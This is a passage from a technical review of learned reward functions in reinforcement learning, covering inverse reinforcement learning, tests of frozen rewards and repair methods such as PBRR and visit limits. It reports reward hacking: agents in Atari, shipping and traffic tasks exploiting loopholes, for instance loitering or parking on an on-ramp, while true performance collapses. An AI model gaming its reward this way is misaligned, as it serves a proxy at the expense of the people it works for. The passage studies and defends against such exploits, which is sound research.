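Undeserved penalties are more likely to survive training than undeserved bonuses. Suppose the designer gave a footbridge a penalty of 20 because her old map showed it as closed. The planner avoids the bridge, and so do experts who learned their routes during the closure, so the penalty survives. If she had mistakenly given the bridge a bonus of 20, the planner would have crossed it constantly while the experts did not, and training would have removed the bonus. The exception is a bonus that the planner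 cannot reach on its training trips.

The learned reward is more likely to inherit errors when the original reward guides the experts. If a mistaken penalty on a bridge makes a navigation app steer everyone away from it, nobody makes the trips that would correct the penalty. In Google Maps, the network's initial rewards were within 2% of the hand-tuned ones, so the final reward for a road that nobody drives probably depends heavily on the original formula.

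Starting from random weights is usually a poor fix, because it replaces the designer's errors in unvisited places with arbitrary values. In Wulfmeier and colleagues' tests, it also led the network to accept more collisions. They suggest that without the hand-written start, the network uses much of its capacity to describe the ground near the recorded paths. A hand-written default is especially valuable for rare hazards such as stairs, where there may never be enough recordings. The errors most likely to survive are excessive penalties, which usually make the robot take unnecessary detours or get stuck. These failures are often less harmful than a fall down the stairs.

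A designer can find out which reward values the data supports by changing the starting point, for instance by doubling every hand-written penalty, and fitting again. Values that return to their previous fitted level come from the demonstrations, while those that stay doubled still come from her hand-written reward. She can then inspect the unsupported values by hand or collect demonstrations that cover them. The final worldwide Google Maps model took 1.4 GPU-years to train, so at that scale the test would be practical only in a few regions.

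### Recordings of the situations the designer had in mind

The person who writes the reward often also decides which demonstrations to record, and is likely to have the same situations in mind for both. If she thinks of deliveries as trips along paved streets, she will record only those. None of the recorded trips crosses or avoids a flower bed, so the gradient for the flower-bed penalty is exactly zero. This would be true even if she had included flower beds in the features and started without a hand-written reward. Another thousand trips on the same streets would make the estimate of the time penalty more precise, and might increase her confidence in the reward without improving the part that is wrong.

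Sometimes a feature appears in the recordings but the experts pay it little attention. *Robots That Know What to Ask* detects such features by how much they vary between demonstrations. The distance between a cup and a laptop should be similar each time if the expert is trying to keep them apart, but vary widely if the expert is concentrating on something else. To learn how much variation to expect in each case, the method first simulates robots that optimise each feature and robots that ignore it. It then finds the set of neglected features that best explains the actual recordings. The variation does not show whether the expert was distracted or indifferent to the feature, so the robot names the feature and asks for more demonstrations.

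In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, this explanation improved the learned reward by 2.1% of the range of possible scores. Extra demonstrations without guidance made it 1.8% worse, and letting participants watch the robot's current behaviour first made it 1.6% worse. Participants had heard all four of the task's objectives beforehand, so even people who know what matters may need a reminder of what to demonstrate. The improvement was small, and the researchers made sure the robot always named the right feature, so the study didn't test whether it would find that feature by itself.

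*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection to correct what the robot has inferred from the imperfect data and to direct people's attention to the uncertain features when they compare trajectories. Comparing trajectories could be easier than giving new demonstrations for someone who struggles to control the cup's angle, height and distance from the laptop all at once.

Looking for high variation would probably miss the flower bed on paved streets, because every recorded trip crosses zero beds and the variation is therefore zero. If the simulated robots had flower beds to cross, this lack of variation would look like careful avoidance. If they had none, the optimising and indifferent robots would behave identically. The method also considers only listed candidate features, and a language model may remove those that seem irrelevant to the task.

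The designer can check more directly by comparing the range of each feature in the recordings with its range where the robot will work. If the recorded trips pass no flower beds, but a third of the streets on the delivery round have one, she needs recordings from those streets before she can trust any penalty for crossing flower beds. It also helps if someone other than the designer chooses where to record, preferably from a list of real delivery addresses.

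## Can an agent exploit the learned reward, and how is that tested?

Even if the experts chose their own routes, people supplied every label, and the list of features is complete, the learned reward is still a proxy. The recordings constrain it on the streets they cover, but its values everywhere else are guesses. An agent trained on it looks for the behaviour with the highest total reward, and that total may be high only because one of the guesses was too high.

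A robot that searches for the route with the highest learned reward tends to pick one whose reward is overestimated. Suppose 100 routes are equally good, and the learned reward misjudges each by a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one minute. The highest learned reward will be about 2.5 minutes too high on average. With 10,000 routes, it will be about 3.9 minutes too high. A stronger optimiser compares more routes, so it overestimates the reward of its chosen route by more. Errors also tend to be larger on streets with few recordings, so the chosen route is likely to use one of those streets.

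Guided cost learning and AIRL remove some of these errors because they train an agent on the reward while they are still fitting it. Errors that this agent didn't find remain, and a new agent may find them.

### Why a low prediction error is not enough

Researchers often check a learned reward on recordings they kept out of training, but a useless reward can pass this test. Suppose the true reward is −1 per minute and the held-out recordings contain 1,000 one-minute steps. The learned reward is right on 999 of them, but the other step crosses a gravel yard, where the network outputs +1. The average error is only 2/1,000 = 0.002, yet a robot that optimises this reward will drive to the yard and circle there forever, gaining 1 per minute and delivering nothing.

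The average error, ε, is weighted by how often the experts visited each place. Suppose the agent visits no place more than C times as often as the experts did in the recordings. The agent's average error is then at most C · ε. For the experts, C is 1 and the error is 0.002. For a robot that spends all its time in the yard, C is 1,000 and the error is 2, the whole gap between +1 and −1. If the experts never enter the yard in the recordings, C has no limit and the bound gives no protection.

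Suppose the learned reward is off by at most ε at every step the robot could take. Over T steps, it can underrate the best behaviour by at most εT and overrate any other behaviour by at most εT, so a robot that maximises the learned reward is guaranteed to get at most 2εT less true reward than the best behaviour would. However, recordings cannot show how large the error is in situations they don't cover.

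*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a learned reward that would mislead an agent, even though the network was trained directly on the true reward. The training data came from the steps an expert policy took in a simple grid world, and on those steps the network's output closely matched the true reward. But a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, suggested that the network had learned a different rule. In a new grid, its reward would have sent an agent to an object that destroys the goal, leaving the agent with a true return of zero.

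### Nine Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, observed the problem in trained agents. They hid the score of nine Atari games from their agents and kept it back as the true reward. The agents learned from demonstrations and comparisons together:

1. An expert game tester recorded between three and nine episodes of each game, and the agent learned to imitate them.
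2. An annotator compared pairs of 1.7-second clips of the agent's play. A reward network learned from the answers through the Bradley-Terry formula.
3. In some runs, a program added automatic labels. It paired early clips of the agent with random clips from the demonstrations and always marked the demonstration as better.
4. The agent trained on the learned reward while the annotator went on comparing new clips, up to 6,800 pairs in total.

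In most runs the annotator was itself a program, which preferred the clip with the higher game score.

With only about 1,000 comparisons, the combined method beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. With more comparisons, it was superhuman in Pong and Enduro. Demonstrations helped most in games where a beginner rarely scores by chance. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents that learned from comparisons alone made no progress.

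The automatic labels also improved results in those two games and in Hero, but they rely on the demonstrator playing better than the agent. In Breakout, the demonstrations averaged only 38 points and never used the winning tactic of tunneling through the wall so that the ball bounces behind it. Labeling these demonstrations as better than the agent's play lowered the agent's score. Agents trained with these labels averaged 85 points, compared with 310 for agents trained on the true score.

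Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward network from the best run of each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though a finished reward should make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward kept rising during training while the game score collapsed.

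Timing seems to be part of the cause. A comparison constrains only the total reward over a clip, so the network can assign the reward to a moment slightly before the agent scores. An agent can then repeat that moment without ever scoring.

Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when the learned reward was frozen. While the annotator was still working, an agent that found a loophole soon produced clips showing it, which the annotator could mark down. They therefore argue that a person should keep giving feedback throughout training. Even with this feedback, the game score sometimes fell temporarily as the predicted reward rose, especially when some labels were wrong. Such a lapse is harmless in Atari, but a delivery robot might drive through someone's garden before the reward is corrected.

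Most of the evidence for continued feedback also comes from experiments in which a program with access to the true score gave the labels. When contractors gave the labels, results were clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Breakout and Pong, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball and taking an easy hit on the restart. In Pong, more human labels still improved the score significantly.

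### Rewards that work only near the recordings

In the Atari experiments, comparisons supplied most of the information. By contrast, *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied rewards learned from demonstrations alone and found that maximum entropy methods overfit the demonstrations. In its simplest task, a point moves across a flat surface to a goal in the centre, and the four demonstrations approach the goal along lines that form an X. A useful reward would rise steadily towards the centre from every direction, but AIRL's reward was high along the X and uniformly low elsewhere. This is a natural result of training a reward to separate experts from everyone else, but it gives an agent that starts between the arms of the X no information about which way to go.

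Their alternative judges a reward by the policy it produces. Let ψ be the weights of the reward network and θ the weights of the policy. Each round has three steps:

1. Improve the policy slightly on the current reward, which changes θ to θ′.
2. Measure the loss L, the average squared difference between the new policy's actions and the experts' actions in the recorded states.
3. Change ψ in the direction that would have made L smaller, using ∂L/∂ψ = (∂L/∂θ′) · (∂θ′/∂ψ).

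The policy explores during the first step, so the reward has to give useful guidance wherever the policy goes, including far from the demonstrations.

New agents then trained from starting points that the demonstrations did not cover. Their final squared distance from the goal averaged 0.04 with BC-IRL's reward, 0.53 with AIRL's and 1.60 with guided cost learning's. In a harder task, a simulated robot arm had to reach targets in a cube 55 cm wide after 100 demonstrations in a 20 cm cube. New agents succeeded 76% of the time with BC-IRL's reward and 34% with AIRL's. AIRL's original policy succeeded 38% of the time without retraining, so its learned reward did not help that far from the data. Each average comes from three runs, and both tasks only involve reaching a point, where a reward for getting closer is unusually easy to extend beyond the demonstrations.

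In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found a related problem with rewards learned from comparisons. They trained the simulated half-cheetah with a fixed number of comparisons but varied how long the agent practised between batches of clips. With more practice, the original agent performed better, but new agents trained from scratch on the finished reward performed worse. They suggest that a well-practised agent supplies clips of good running but few of the earlier stages, so the reward network has little information about how a beginner should improve. They tested this explanation only by looking at the datasets, and the effect did not appear in a small grid world.

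In another grid world, agents earned reward by staying in the inner of two rooms. The original agents seldom visited the outer room, and single reward networks often gave some cell there a high value by accident. Some new agents went to such a cell and stayed, earning almost no true reward. Averaging the values from five networks removed these failures. The networks make different mistakes, so if one wrongly gives a cell +5 and the other four give it 0, the average is only +1, which may be too little to attract the agent. Averaging won't help when all five networks make the same mistake, as they will if it comes from the data.

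Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also use several rewards. They keep every reward that explains the demonstrations nearly as well as the best one, and train a policy to minimize its largest regret across that set rather than averaging the rewards. Suppose flower-bed penalties of 3, 4.2 and 8 all fit the recordings acceptably, and the robot reaches a street where the detour takes five extra minutes. Its regret is at most 3 if it crosses the bed (when the penalty is 8) and at most 2 if it takes the detour (when the penalty is 3). It therefore takes the detour, whereas a robot that relied on the single best fit of 4.2 would cross. Zhou and Li report better results than standard imitation methods with few demonstrations and in changed environments. The method depends on the set containing at least one reward that suits the task, which nobody can check from the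 demonstrations.

### Retraining from scratch with several seeds

A designer needs to find these failures before relying on the reward. The tests below start with the conditions under which she learned it, because a reward that fails there is not worth testing further.

The first test is to freeze the reward and train new agents on it, each with a different random *seed*. The seed is a number that determines a network's initial weights and the other random choices in training. This test catches rewards that worked only because they changed along with one particular agent. In the point task of Szot and colleagues, guided cost learning trained a policy alongside its reward, and that policy reached the goal almost exactly. New agents trained on the finished reward, from the same starting points, ended at a squared distance of 2.07 from the goal.

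McKinney and colleagues argue that a method that fails this test has learned a policy, and that its "reward" was just an aid to training. The failure matters a great deal to a designer who wants a repaired reward for next year's robot, but not to one who only wants a working agent, since she can keep the agent and discard the reward.

A recent study of real ships shows that other measures of a learned reward predict little about the results of retraining. Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (*Does Latent Context Help?*, 2026) learned rewards from 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. They measured how well each reward predicted the moves of ships that were not in the training data, then froze it and trained new agents on it to reach given destinations.

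| Learned reward | Log-likelihood per move | New agents reaching the destination |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of features | −1.76 | 17.5% |
| Neural network | −1.49 | 59.1% |
| AIRL with its shaping term removed | −1.43 | 80.9% |
| Neural network adjusted to each ship (original code) | −1.29 | 35.0% |

A log-likelihood closer to zero means better prediction. For comparison, an agent that moves at random reaches 8.9% of destinations. The reward that predicted best was one of the worst for training, and its result varied so much between seeds (a standard deviation of 24 percentage points over three seeds) that one lucky run could have made it look good. The weighted sum came last in both columns but produced the most realistic complete routes when the researchers computed them directly from the reward. GAIL's discriminator also trained new agents to reach 61.7% of destinations, although in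 theory it retains nothing reusable once training reaches equilibrium. In practice, training stops well before that point, so the discriminator's scores evidently still contained some information about the goal.

Retraining can miss a loophole if none of the new agents finds it. If they all use the same algorithm and start in the same place, they may explore similar behavior even with ten different random seeds. The test also requires a way to judge the new agents. The shipping study could count arrivals, but that count doesn't show whether a ship kept a safe distance from ice.

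### Training for longer

Agents often find a loophole only after they have learned the task reasonably well. In the shipping study, new agents trained on the weighted sum at first reached their destinations more often, up to 38.5% of the time. With further training this fell to 17.5%, because they learned to loiter in areas of high reward. Stopping at the peak would have more than doubled the reported success rate. The same can happen to a reward repaired with comparisons. One that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repaired still worked with new seeds but deteriorated when agents trained for much longer than during the repair.

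Longer training can also show that a reward is better than it first looked. AIRL's reward in the point task looked poor after 5 million steps, but after 15 million the squared distance had fallen to 0.08. The reward peaked close to the goal but gave so little guidance elsewhere that the agent took a long time to find the peak.

The designer can tell these cases apart by comparing how much learned reward the failed agent and a good agent earn. If the failed agent earns less, it hasn't optimised the reward properly, and more training may help. If it earns more while behaving worse, as the agents in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye did, the reward is wrong, and more training will make its behaviour worse.

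No amount of training can prove that a reward is safe, because an agent can settle on one behavior and stop exploring. Further training then does not test the reward on new behavior. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, some loopholes appeared only with larger networks, so the designer should also test the reward with a more capable agent than the one she plans to use.

### Changing the environment

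A learned reward that still works when a new agent is trained on it may depend on the streets where it was learned. To test this, the designer can move the starting points, block a route or change how the robot handles, then train a new agent in the changed conditions. AIRL's state-only reward partly passed a similar test, in which a simulated ant with two disabled legs learned to crawl.

More demonstrations do not always improve the result. Villin and colleagues prove that the loss in an unseen environment is at most the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as the experts provide more demonstrations. The second comes from aspects of the reward that none of the recorded environments reveals, so more demonstrations in those environments do not change it.

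The experiments used random environments with 20 states and 100 demonstrations, and measured the worst-case loss across 1,000 environments that the methods had not seen. In the most varied set of environments, a reward learned in a single environment had a loss of 0.24, compared with 0.20 for a cloned policy. The learned reward therefore transferred slightly worse than copied actions, although better transfer is the usual argument for learning a reward. Rewards learned from demonstrations across ten environments had losses between 0.13 and 0.20, depending on how the method chose among the ten. These figures are probably optimistic because the environments were tiny and the expert followed the assumed model exactly.

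The designer will tend to test changes she has already thought of. A learned reward can pass every test with closed streets and still fail when it snows. A poor result can also mean that the new conditions are harder. In simulation, training another agent on the true reward under the same conditions shows how much of the drop in performance comes from the learned reward.

### Comparing predicted returns with people's judgements

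Next, the designer tests whether trips with higher learned returns are better. The designer collects trips from the new agents at several stages of training, adds some from experts, and has people rate them without seeing the learned reward. If the learned return rises from one stage to the next while the ratings fall, the agent is exploiting the reward.

Under Zhou and Li's definition, a reward suits its task if every acceptable policy earns a higher return than every unacceptable one. A single unacceptable policy that outscores an acceptable one is therefore enough to fail the reward. This standard is weaker than requiring the correct value for every trip, and people can usually judge whether a delivery was acceptable even if they can't say by how many minutes.

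A test for exploitation has to use episodes from agents that optimised the learned reward after it was frozen. Ibarz and colleagues plotted predicted against true reward for agents trained alongside the reward model. When a program supplied the labels, the two agreed reasonably well in most games, including Montezuma's Revenge. Yet a new agent trained on the frozen reward in Montezuma's Revenge learned to exploit it. The plot could not have revealed this loophole because the original agent's play did not include it.

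Some current work has the same gap. Chen and colleagues trained new agents on their recovered rewards in a maze and the simulated kitchen. For the robot hand and a block-pushing task, they instead checked whether the reward could distinguish good trajectories from bad ones they had prepared. This shows that the reward can detect familiar kinds of failure, but not what an agent would do to increase its reward.

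People also make mistakes or share the designer's blind spots. The contractors who valued hitting the ball would have given high ratings to play that hit the ball but lost the match. Raters who watch short clips may miss damage that shows only later, such as a flower bed that dies a week after the robot drove over it.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

Comparing two rewards directly avoids the cost of training agents, but the comparison has to ignore differences in scale and shaping. A measure called EPIC, which McKinney and colleagues used, does this in three steps:

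1. Convert each reward to a standard form that is the same whatever potential-based shaping it contains.
2. Rescale both to the same overall size.
3. Take the root of the average squared difference over a chosen set of transitions, called the *coverage distribution*.

The distance that Skalse and Abate used in their work on wrong behavioural models belongs to a related family called STARC.

Outside a simulation, the designer has no true reward to compare the learned one with. She can still split the demonstrations in half, learn a reward from each half and measure the distance between the two rewards. A large distance means that the demonstrations don't determine the reward. A small distance doesn't show that the learned reward is correct, because both halves could lead to the same wrong reward.

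The EPIC distance depends on the coverage distribution. If the gravel yard makes up one transition in 1,000, an error there hardly changes the distance, just as it hardly changed the average prediction error. A uniform distribution over all possible transitions gives the yard more weight but also counts errors in places that no competent robot would enter. McKinney and colleagues found a harmless increase of this sort in a 10-by-10 grid, where the learned rewards' distance from the true reward began to rise after about 400,000 training steps, but new agents trained on them did no worse. A distance is therefore most useful for choosing which rewards to retrain on first.

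### Inspecting the largest corrections

Finally, the designer can check what the demonstrations changed by putting the hand-written and learned rewards on the same scale, subtracting one from the other, and examining the places with the largest differences. The Google Maps researchers found the gate in Nottingham this way. She should look most closely at places like the gravel yard, where the learned reward is much higher than the hand-written one, the new agent goes often, and there are few recordings.

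A large difference between the hand-written and learned rewards can be harmless. If the network adds 5 for entering a lane and subtracts 5 for leaving it, the two corrections cancel on every trip through the lane. Converting both rewards to EPIC's standard form before comparing them would remove these corrections. A more serious problem is that this test can't find errors the learned reward inherits from the hand-written one. For example, if neither reward accounts for flower beds, the difference there is zero and the list doesn't include them.

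Inspection is harder when the reward is a large network that takes images as input. Saliency maps help a little, and Beigi and colleagues split a reward into features that an auditor can read. *GRACE* (2025) has a language model write the reward as a program. On the simulated ant, agents trained with its rewards had average scores of about 5,700 or 6,100, depending on the language model, compared with 4,300 for AIRL and 6,200 for agents trained on the true reward. On a simulated humanoid, AIRL did better than GRACE with either language model. Recovering each reward took about 2,000 calls to the language model. A designer can read such a program line by line and look for conditions that an agent could meet without doing the task. But she could also read her hand-written reward this way, and careful reading did not reveal that it left out the flower bed.

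## Are comparisons or limits on the policy a better repair?

Someone who overlooked the flower bed when reading the reward would still notice the robot driving over it. The designer can use this without inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in two ways. One is to ask people to compare the robot's trips with acceptable ones, then fit a correction term to their answers. The other is to leave the reward unchanged and keep the robot close to a policy that imitates people. Researchers have tested both on tasks where optimising the hand-written reward goes badly wrong.

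### Comparing the agent with a reference policy

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues developed the fullest version of the first approach, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR). It starts from a hand-written reward and a *reference policy*, a known way of doing the task that might imitate a few demonstrations. The correction term Δ starts at zero, and each round has four steps:

1. Train an agent on r_hand + Δ.
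2. Record trajectories from the agent and from the reference policy.
3. Pair each agent trajectory with each reference trajectory and ask a person which is better.
4. Refit Δ, a neural network, to all the answers so far.

If the agent can find a loophole in the reward, it does so in step 1, and a person sees it in step 3. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a choice among n options. The hand-written reward ranks a bad option first and the best one second, while the reference policy always picks a mediocre one. A single comparison shows that the bad option is worse than the mediocre one, and lowering the bad option's reward is enough to make the agent switch to the best one. With random pairs, this would take n/2 comparisons on average, or 500 for 1,000 options. They built the example to favour their method, but it resembles the on-ramp and lagoon cases, where a single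 exploit keeps the agent from behaving sensibly.

### Lowering bad trips instead of raising good ones

Comparisons alone do not determine where a correction should go. Suppose people prefer route B to route A in 90% of comparisons, while the hand-written reward gives B −6 and A −4. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, B must score about 2.2 more than A to fit these answers, so Δ must favour B by 4.2. We could either add 4.2 to the lane on route B or subtract 4.2 from the flower bed on route A. But on another delivery, the direct route might take 5 minutes and pass no flowers, while a detour through the same lane takes 8. The lane bonus would give the detour −8 + 4.2 = −3.8, which beats the direct route's −5, so the robot would take the detour needlessly. It would go straight to the customer if we had penalised the flower bed instead.

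PBRR therefore adds two terms to the usual loss. Let Δ(τ) be the total correction along trajectory τ. The method minimises

L_pref + λ₁L₊ + λ₂L₋.

- L_pref is the Bradley-Terry loss for r_hand + Δ.
- L₊ covers pairs that the hand-written reward already ranks as the person does. It is the average of Δ(τ₁)² + Δ(τ₂)², so it discourages any correction to them.
- L₋ covers pairs that the hand-written reward ranks wrongly. It is the average of Δ(τ)² for the preferred trajectory alone, which makes it cheaper to lower the other one.

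These terms suit a hand-written reward that is too high. In case it is too low instead, both weights shrink as evidence accumulates. Each weight is 10 divided by the number of pairs that the hand-written reward ranks correctly.

Inconsistent answers spread the correction across both routes. The 10% of comparisons that favour route A agree with the hand-written reward, so L₊ penalises changing the reward for either route. Once the weights are small, the correction with the lowest penalty in this two-route example is −2.8 on A and +1.4 on B. Some of the unwanted bonus returns, but too little to cause the pointless detour.

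### Four faulty rewards

| Task | Fault in the hand-written reward | What the agent learns | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when few people are infected | Imitates restrictions that governments used |
| Glucose | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | Imitates a few runs of a simple automatic controller |
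| Traffic | Counts average velocity instead of commuting time | Blocks the on-ramp | Imitates a few runs of a standard model of human driving |
| Tomatoes | Counts tomatoes that look watered | Stays at a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered | Trained on a layout with only some of the tomatoes |

The first three tasks come from Pan and colleagues, and the fourth is a small grid world. The glucose task swaps the two rewards in Pan and colleagues' experiment, so that agents train on cost and the patient's health is the true reward. This removes the objection that the training reward was the better goal. Three of the reference policies imitate demonstrations or recorded behaviour, but only the pandemic policy is ultimately based on human decisions.

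A program, rather than a person, answered the comparisons by sampling from the Bradley-Terry model, using the true reward over whole trajectories, or over thirds of them in the glucose task. One round took 361 comparisons in the traffic and tomato tasks, 1,521 in the glucose task and 6,241 in the pandemic task. At 5 seconds each, a person would need between half an hour and nearly nine hours per round, and judging a whole simulated epidemic would surely take longer than 5 seconds. The work may take less time than this, because the 6,241 pairs involve only 79 trajectories from each policy, and someone could rate each trajectory once and derive the comparisons from the ratings.

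A vision-language model, which interprets images as well as text, could also supply the labels. *CoRe* uses feedback from such models and combines a hand-designed reward with a learned residual. Using a model to label would make thousands of comparisons practical, but the correction could reproduce the model's errors.

### How well the repair works

The closest alternative to PBRR is in *Residual Reward Models for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Nabail and Rhinehart, 2025), which also adds a learned term to an existing reward and fits it to comparisons. Its network takes the existing reward's value as an extra input. With several starting rewards, even a negated one, the method improved on ordinary learning from comparisons. It also sped up learning on a physical robot arm.

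Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared PBRR with their own version of this method, with learning a reward from scratch, and with several methods that hold the agent near the reference policy. After two updates, PBRR performed much better than all of them in the pandemic, glucose and tomato tasks. In the traffic task, it only matched learning from scratch. By the end of the experiments, PBRR had matched or beaten every other method in all four tasks, and its agents outperformed the reference policy in each.

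The main results average only three random seeds. The researchers later added six more, but ran them for fewer rounds in every task except the tomato task. PBRR was significantly better than every rival method in at least one round of the pandemic, glucose and tomato tasks, which is a lenient standard because each task has several rounds. In the traffic task, at least one rival did about as well as PBRR. No rival was significantly better than PBRR in any task after the comparisons began.

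The tomato task shows how the other methods go wrong. After 1,800 comparisons, the reward learned from scratch favoured visiting tomatoes, but it gave credit for every visit even though a tomato needs watering only once, so the agent stayed at a single tomato. The residual method's pairs came from the agent's own trips, which went to the sprinkler and passed three tomatoes on the way. Those comparisons could show that passing more of the three was better, but contained no information about the tomatoes in the other half of the grid. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that Cao and colleagues had better results because the starting rewards in their robot tasks already led the agent to make real progress.

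PBRR without its two extra terms also failed. It raised the reward for the three tomatoes that the reference policy waters, and the agent then went to those and ignored the rest.

Replacing the skilled reference policy with a randomly initialised one hardly changed PBRR's results. This suggests that PBRR uses demonstrations mainly as a contrast, and gets most of its information about good behaviour from the comparisons and the hand-written reward. However, PBRR did not reach near-optimal performance in the tomato task when the researchers replaced the hand-written reward with a random network.

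Training new agents for longer than during the repair eventually lowered their scores in the glucose task, but it raised them in the pandemic task and did not lower them in the traffic task. The researchers recommend training new agents for the same number of steps as during the repair, but this helps little if the designer expects to use a stronger algorithm later.

If comparisons are error-free and cover every pair of trajectories, PBRR also guarantees that any policy left unchanged by a round is at least as good as the reference. That policy may still fall short of the best one. If the agent has settled on a behaviour that beats the reference, and the hand-written reward wrongly ranks a better behaviour below it, every new comparison confirms the current ranking and the error remains. A version of PBRR that explores more deliberately has a stronger theoretical bound, but the researchers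 could not run it on the four tasks because its calculations are intractable there.

### Keeping the agent near familiar states

Laidlaw and colleagues leave the faulty reward as it is. Their agent maximises

(return under r_hand) − λ√χ²,

where χ² measures how far the agent's visits depart from those of a base policy. For each state and action, divide the agent's share of visits by the base policy's share and subtract 1. The average of this number over the agent's visits is χ². A discriminator similar to GAIL's estimates the ratios during training.

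This works when ordinary behaviour rarely reaches the loophole. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so if an agent parks there, the ratio of its time in that situation to theirs is enormous. If a situation takes up 0.1% of the base policy's time and the agent moves there permanently, χ² is 999. The more common Kullback-Leibler divergence is only 6.9, because it grows with the logarithm of the ratio.

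The limit needs to apply to the states a policy visits, since similar actions can lead to very different states. In the glucose task, a policy can give only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, and the patient's glucose can still drift far outside the healthy range.

Laidlaw and colleagues measured the true reward in the same four kinds of task. Higher values are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

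| Task | Base policy | Faulty reward, no limit | Faulty reward, limited visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The limit prevented the collapse everywhere. In traffic and glucose, it also closed about 85% of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward, without needing any labels. These results are medians over five seeds at the best value of λ, and finding that value required the true reward.

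In the pandemic task the limit closed only 11% of the gap, probably because the best policy looks quite different from what governments did. The limit penalises unfamiliar behaviour whether it is an improvement or an exploit. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' tomato grid, the reference policy waters three tomatoes, so watering the others counts as a departure, just as standing at the sprinkler does. A large λ confines the agent to the three tomatoes, and a small one lets it go to the sprinkler. PBRR did better than this method even though Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the true reward to choose the method's best limit.

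The theory also requires the hand-written reward to correlate positively with the true one over the base policy's behaviour. This fails on the delivery robot's street because the fast trips are the ones that cross the flowers. With a penalty of 4.2 for crossing them, the correlation over the experts' trips is −1. A designer who doesn't know this might assume a correlation of r = 0.5. The recommended strength is λ = σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the hand-written reward under the base policy. If each trip is treated as a single choice, σ is 0.6 and λ is 0.52. Taking route A on every trip then saves 1.8 minutes on average and incurs a penalty of only 1.56 for departing from the base policy, so the robot crosses the flowers every time.

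The limit allows this because the experts themselves cross the bed on 10% of trips. Limits on visits work well for preventing behaviour that people almost never engage in, but much less well when the reward omits a drawback that people weigh up and sometimes accept.

### Marking bad behaviour and giving the reason

A comparison shows which trip was better but not why. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) presents ITERS, a method that also collects the reason. ITERS trains an agent for a while, then shows a person the 10 episodes that score highest under the current reward, where exploits are most likely to appear. The person marks a stretch of bad behaviour and names the feature, action or rule behind the objection.

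A program then generates 10,000 variants of the marked stretch, keeping whatever the person named and randomising the rest. A network learns from these variants to predict how often the person has marked such behaviour. The next round uses this prediction, multiplied by a weight λ, as a penalty.

If someone marks the delivery robot's crossing as bad and gives the flower bed as the reason, the variants of that example keep the flower bed but randomize the mud, dogs and time of day. The robot then learns to link the penalty to the flowers, whereas comparisons might need examples from many streets to rule out the mud as the cause. However, the robot must already be able to detect flower beds, and the person has to give the right reason.

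Gajcin and colleagues tested ITERS on three rewards with one consideration missing, using a program as the user:

- In a grid world, the reward charged 1 for each step forward, paid 1 for reaching the goal and charged nothing for turning. The agent turned on the spot forever. An average of 3 marks corrected it.
- In a stock-keeping task, the reward omitted delivery costs, and the user objected to more than five orders a week. This took about 4 marks.
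- In a motorway simulation, the reward omitted a penalty for changing lanes. This took about 123 marks, because the unwanted behaviour could occur in many more ways.

The best λ was 0.1 in the grid world, 0.5 in the stock-keeping task and 2 on the motorway, where smaller values did not correct the behaviour within 50 rounds. The researchers found these values by trial and error, which brings back some of the guesswork of writing rewards by hand. They did not compare ITERS with any other method. On the motorway they plotted only the number of lane changes, because the agents trained on the faulty and true rewards differed little in overall score.

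### Correcting individual actions

People can also show the agent a better action for a moment when it went wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a person watches a short clip, picks one moment and supplies an alternative action. This is easier than demonstrating a whole task, and it covers situations that the agent gets into but an expert might not.

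Each round begins by adjusting the agent's value estimates so that the corrected action beats every alternative by a fixed margin. For a state s and corrected action a*, the loss is

max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a*),

where m(a) is 0 for the corrected action and a constant for all others. The agent then resumes ordinary training on the hand-written reward, with this loss still in force. It also treats its own recent choices in unlabelled states as if they were corrections, which steadies training and reduces the number of labels needed.

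At the delivery robot's corner, the estimated values are −4 for heading towards route A and −6 for route B. With a margin of 1, a correction towards B produces a loss of 3, which falls to zero only when B's value exceeds A's by at least 1. Training on the hand-written reward keeps moving the estimates back towards −4 and −6, so the outcome depends on how heavily each loss is weighted. The fault also remains in the reward, so a new robot trained on it would need the corrections again.

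The Atari experiment shows that corrections speed up learning, but it provides little evidence about whether they can repair a wrong reward, because the simulated labeller had itself learned from the proxy reward, a simplified version of the game's score. In Boxing, an agent trained only on the proxy reward scored 2, agents that copied the corrections scored between 21 and 25, and an agent that used both scored 62, compared with 66 for the labeller.

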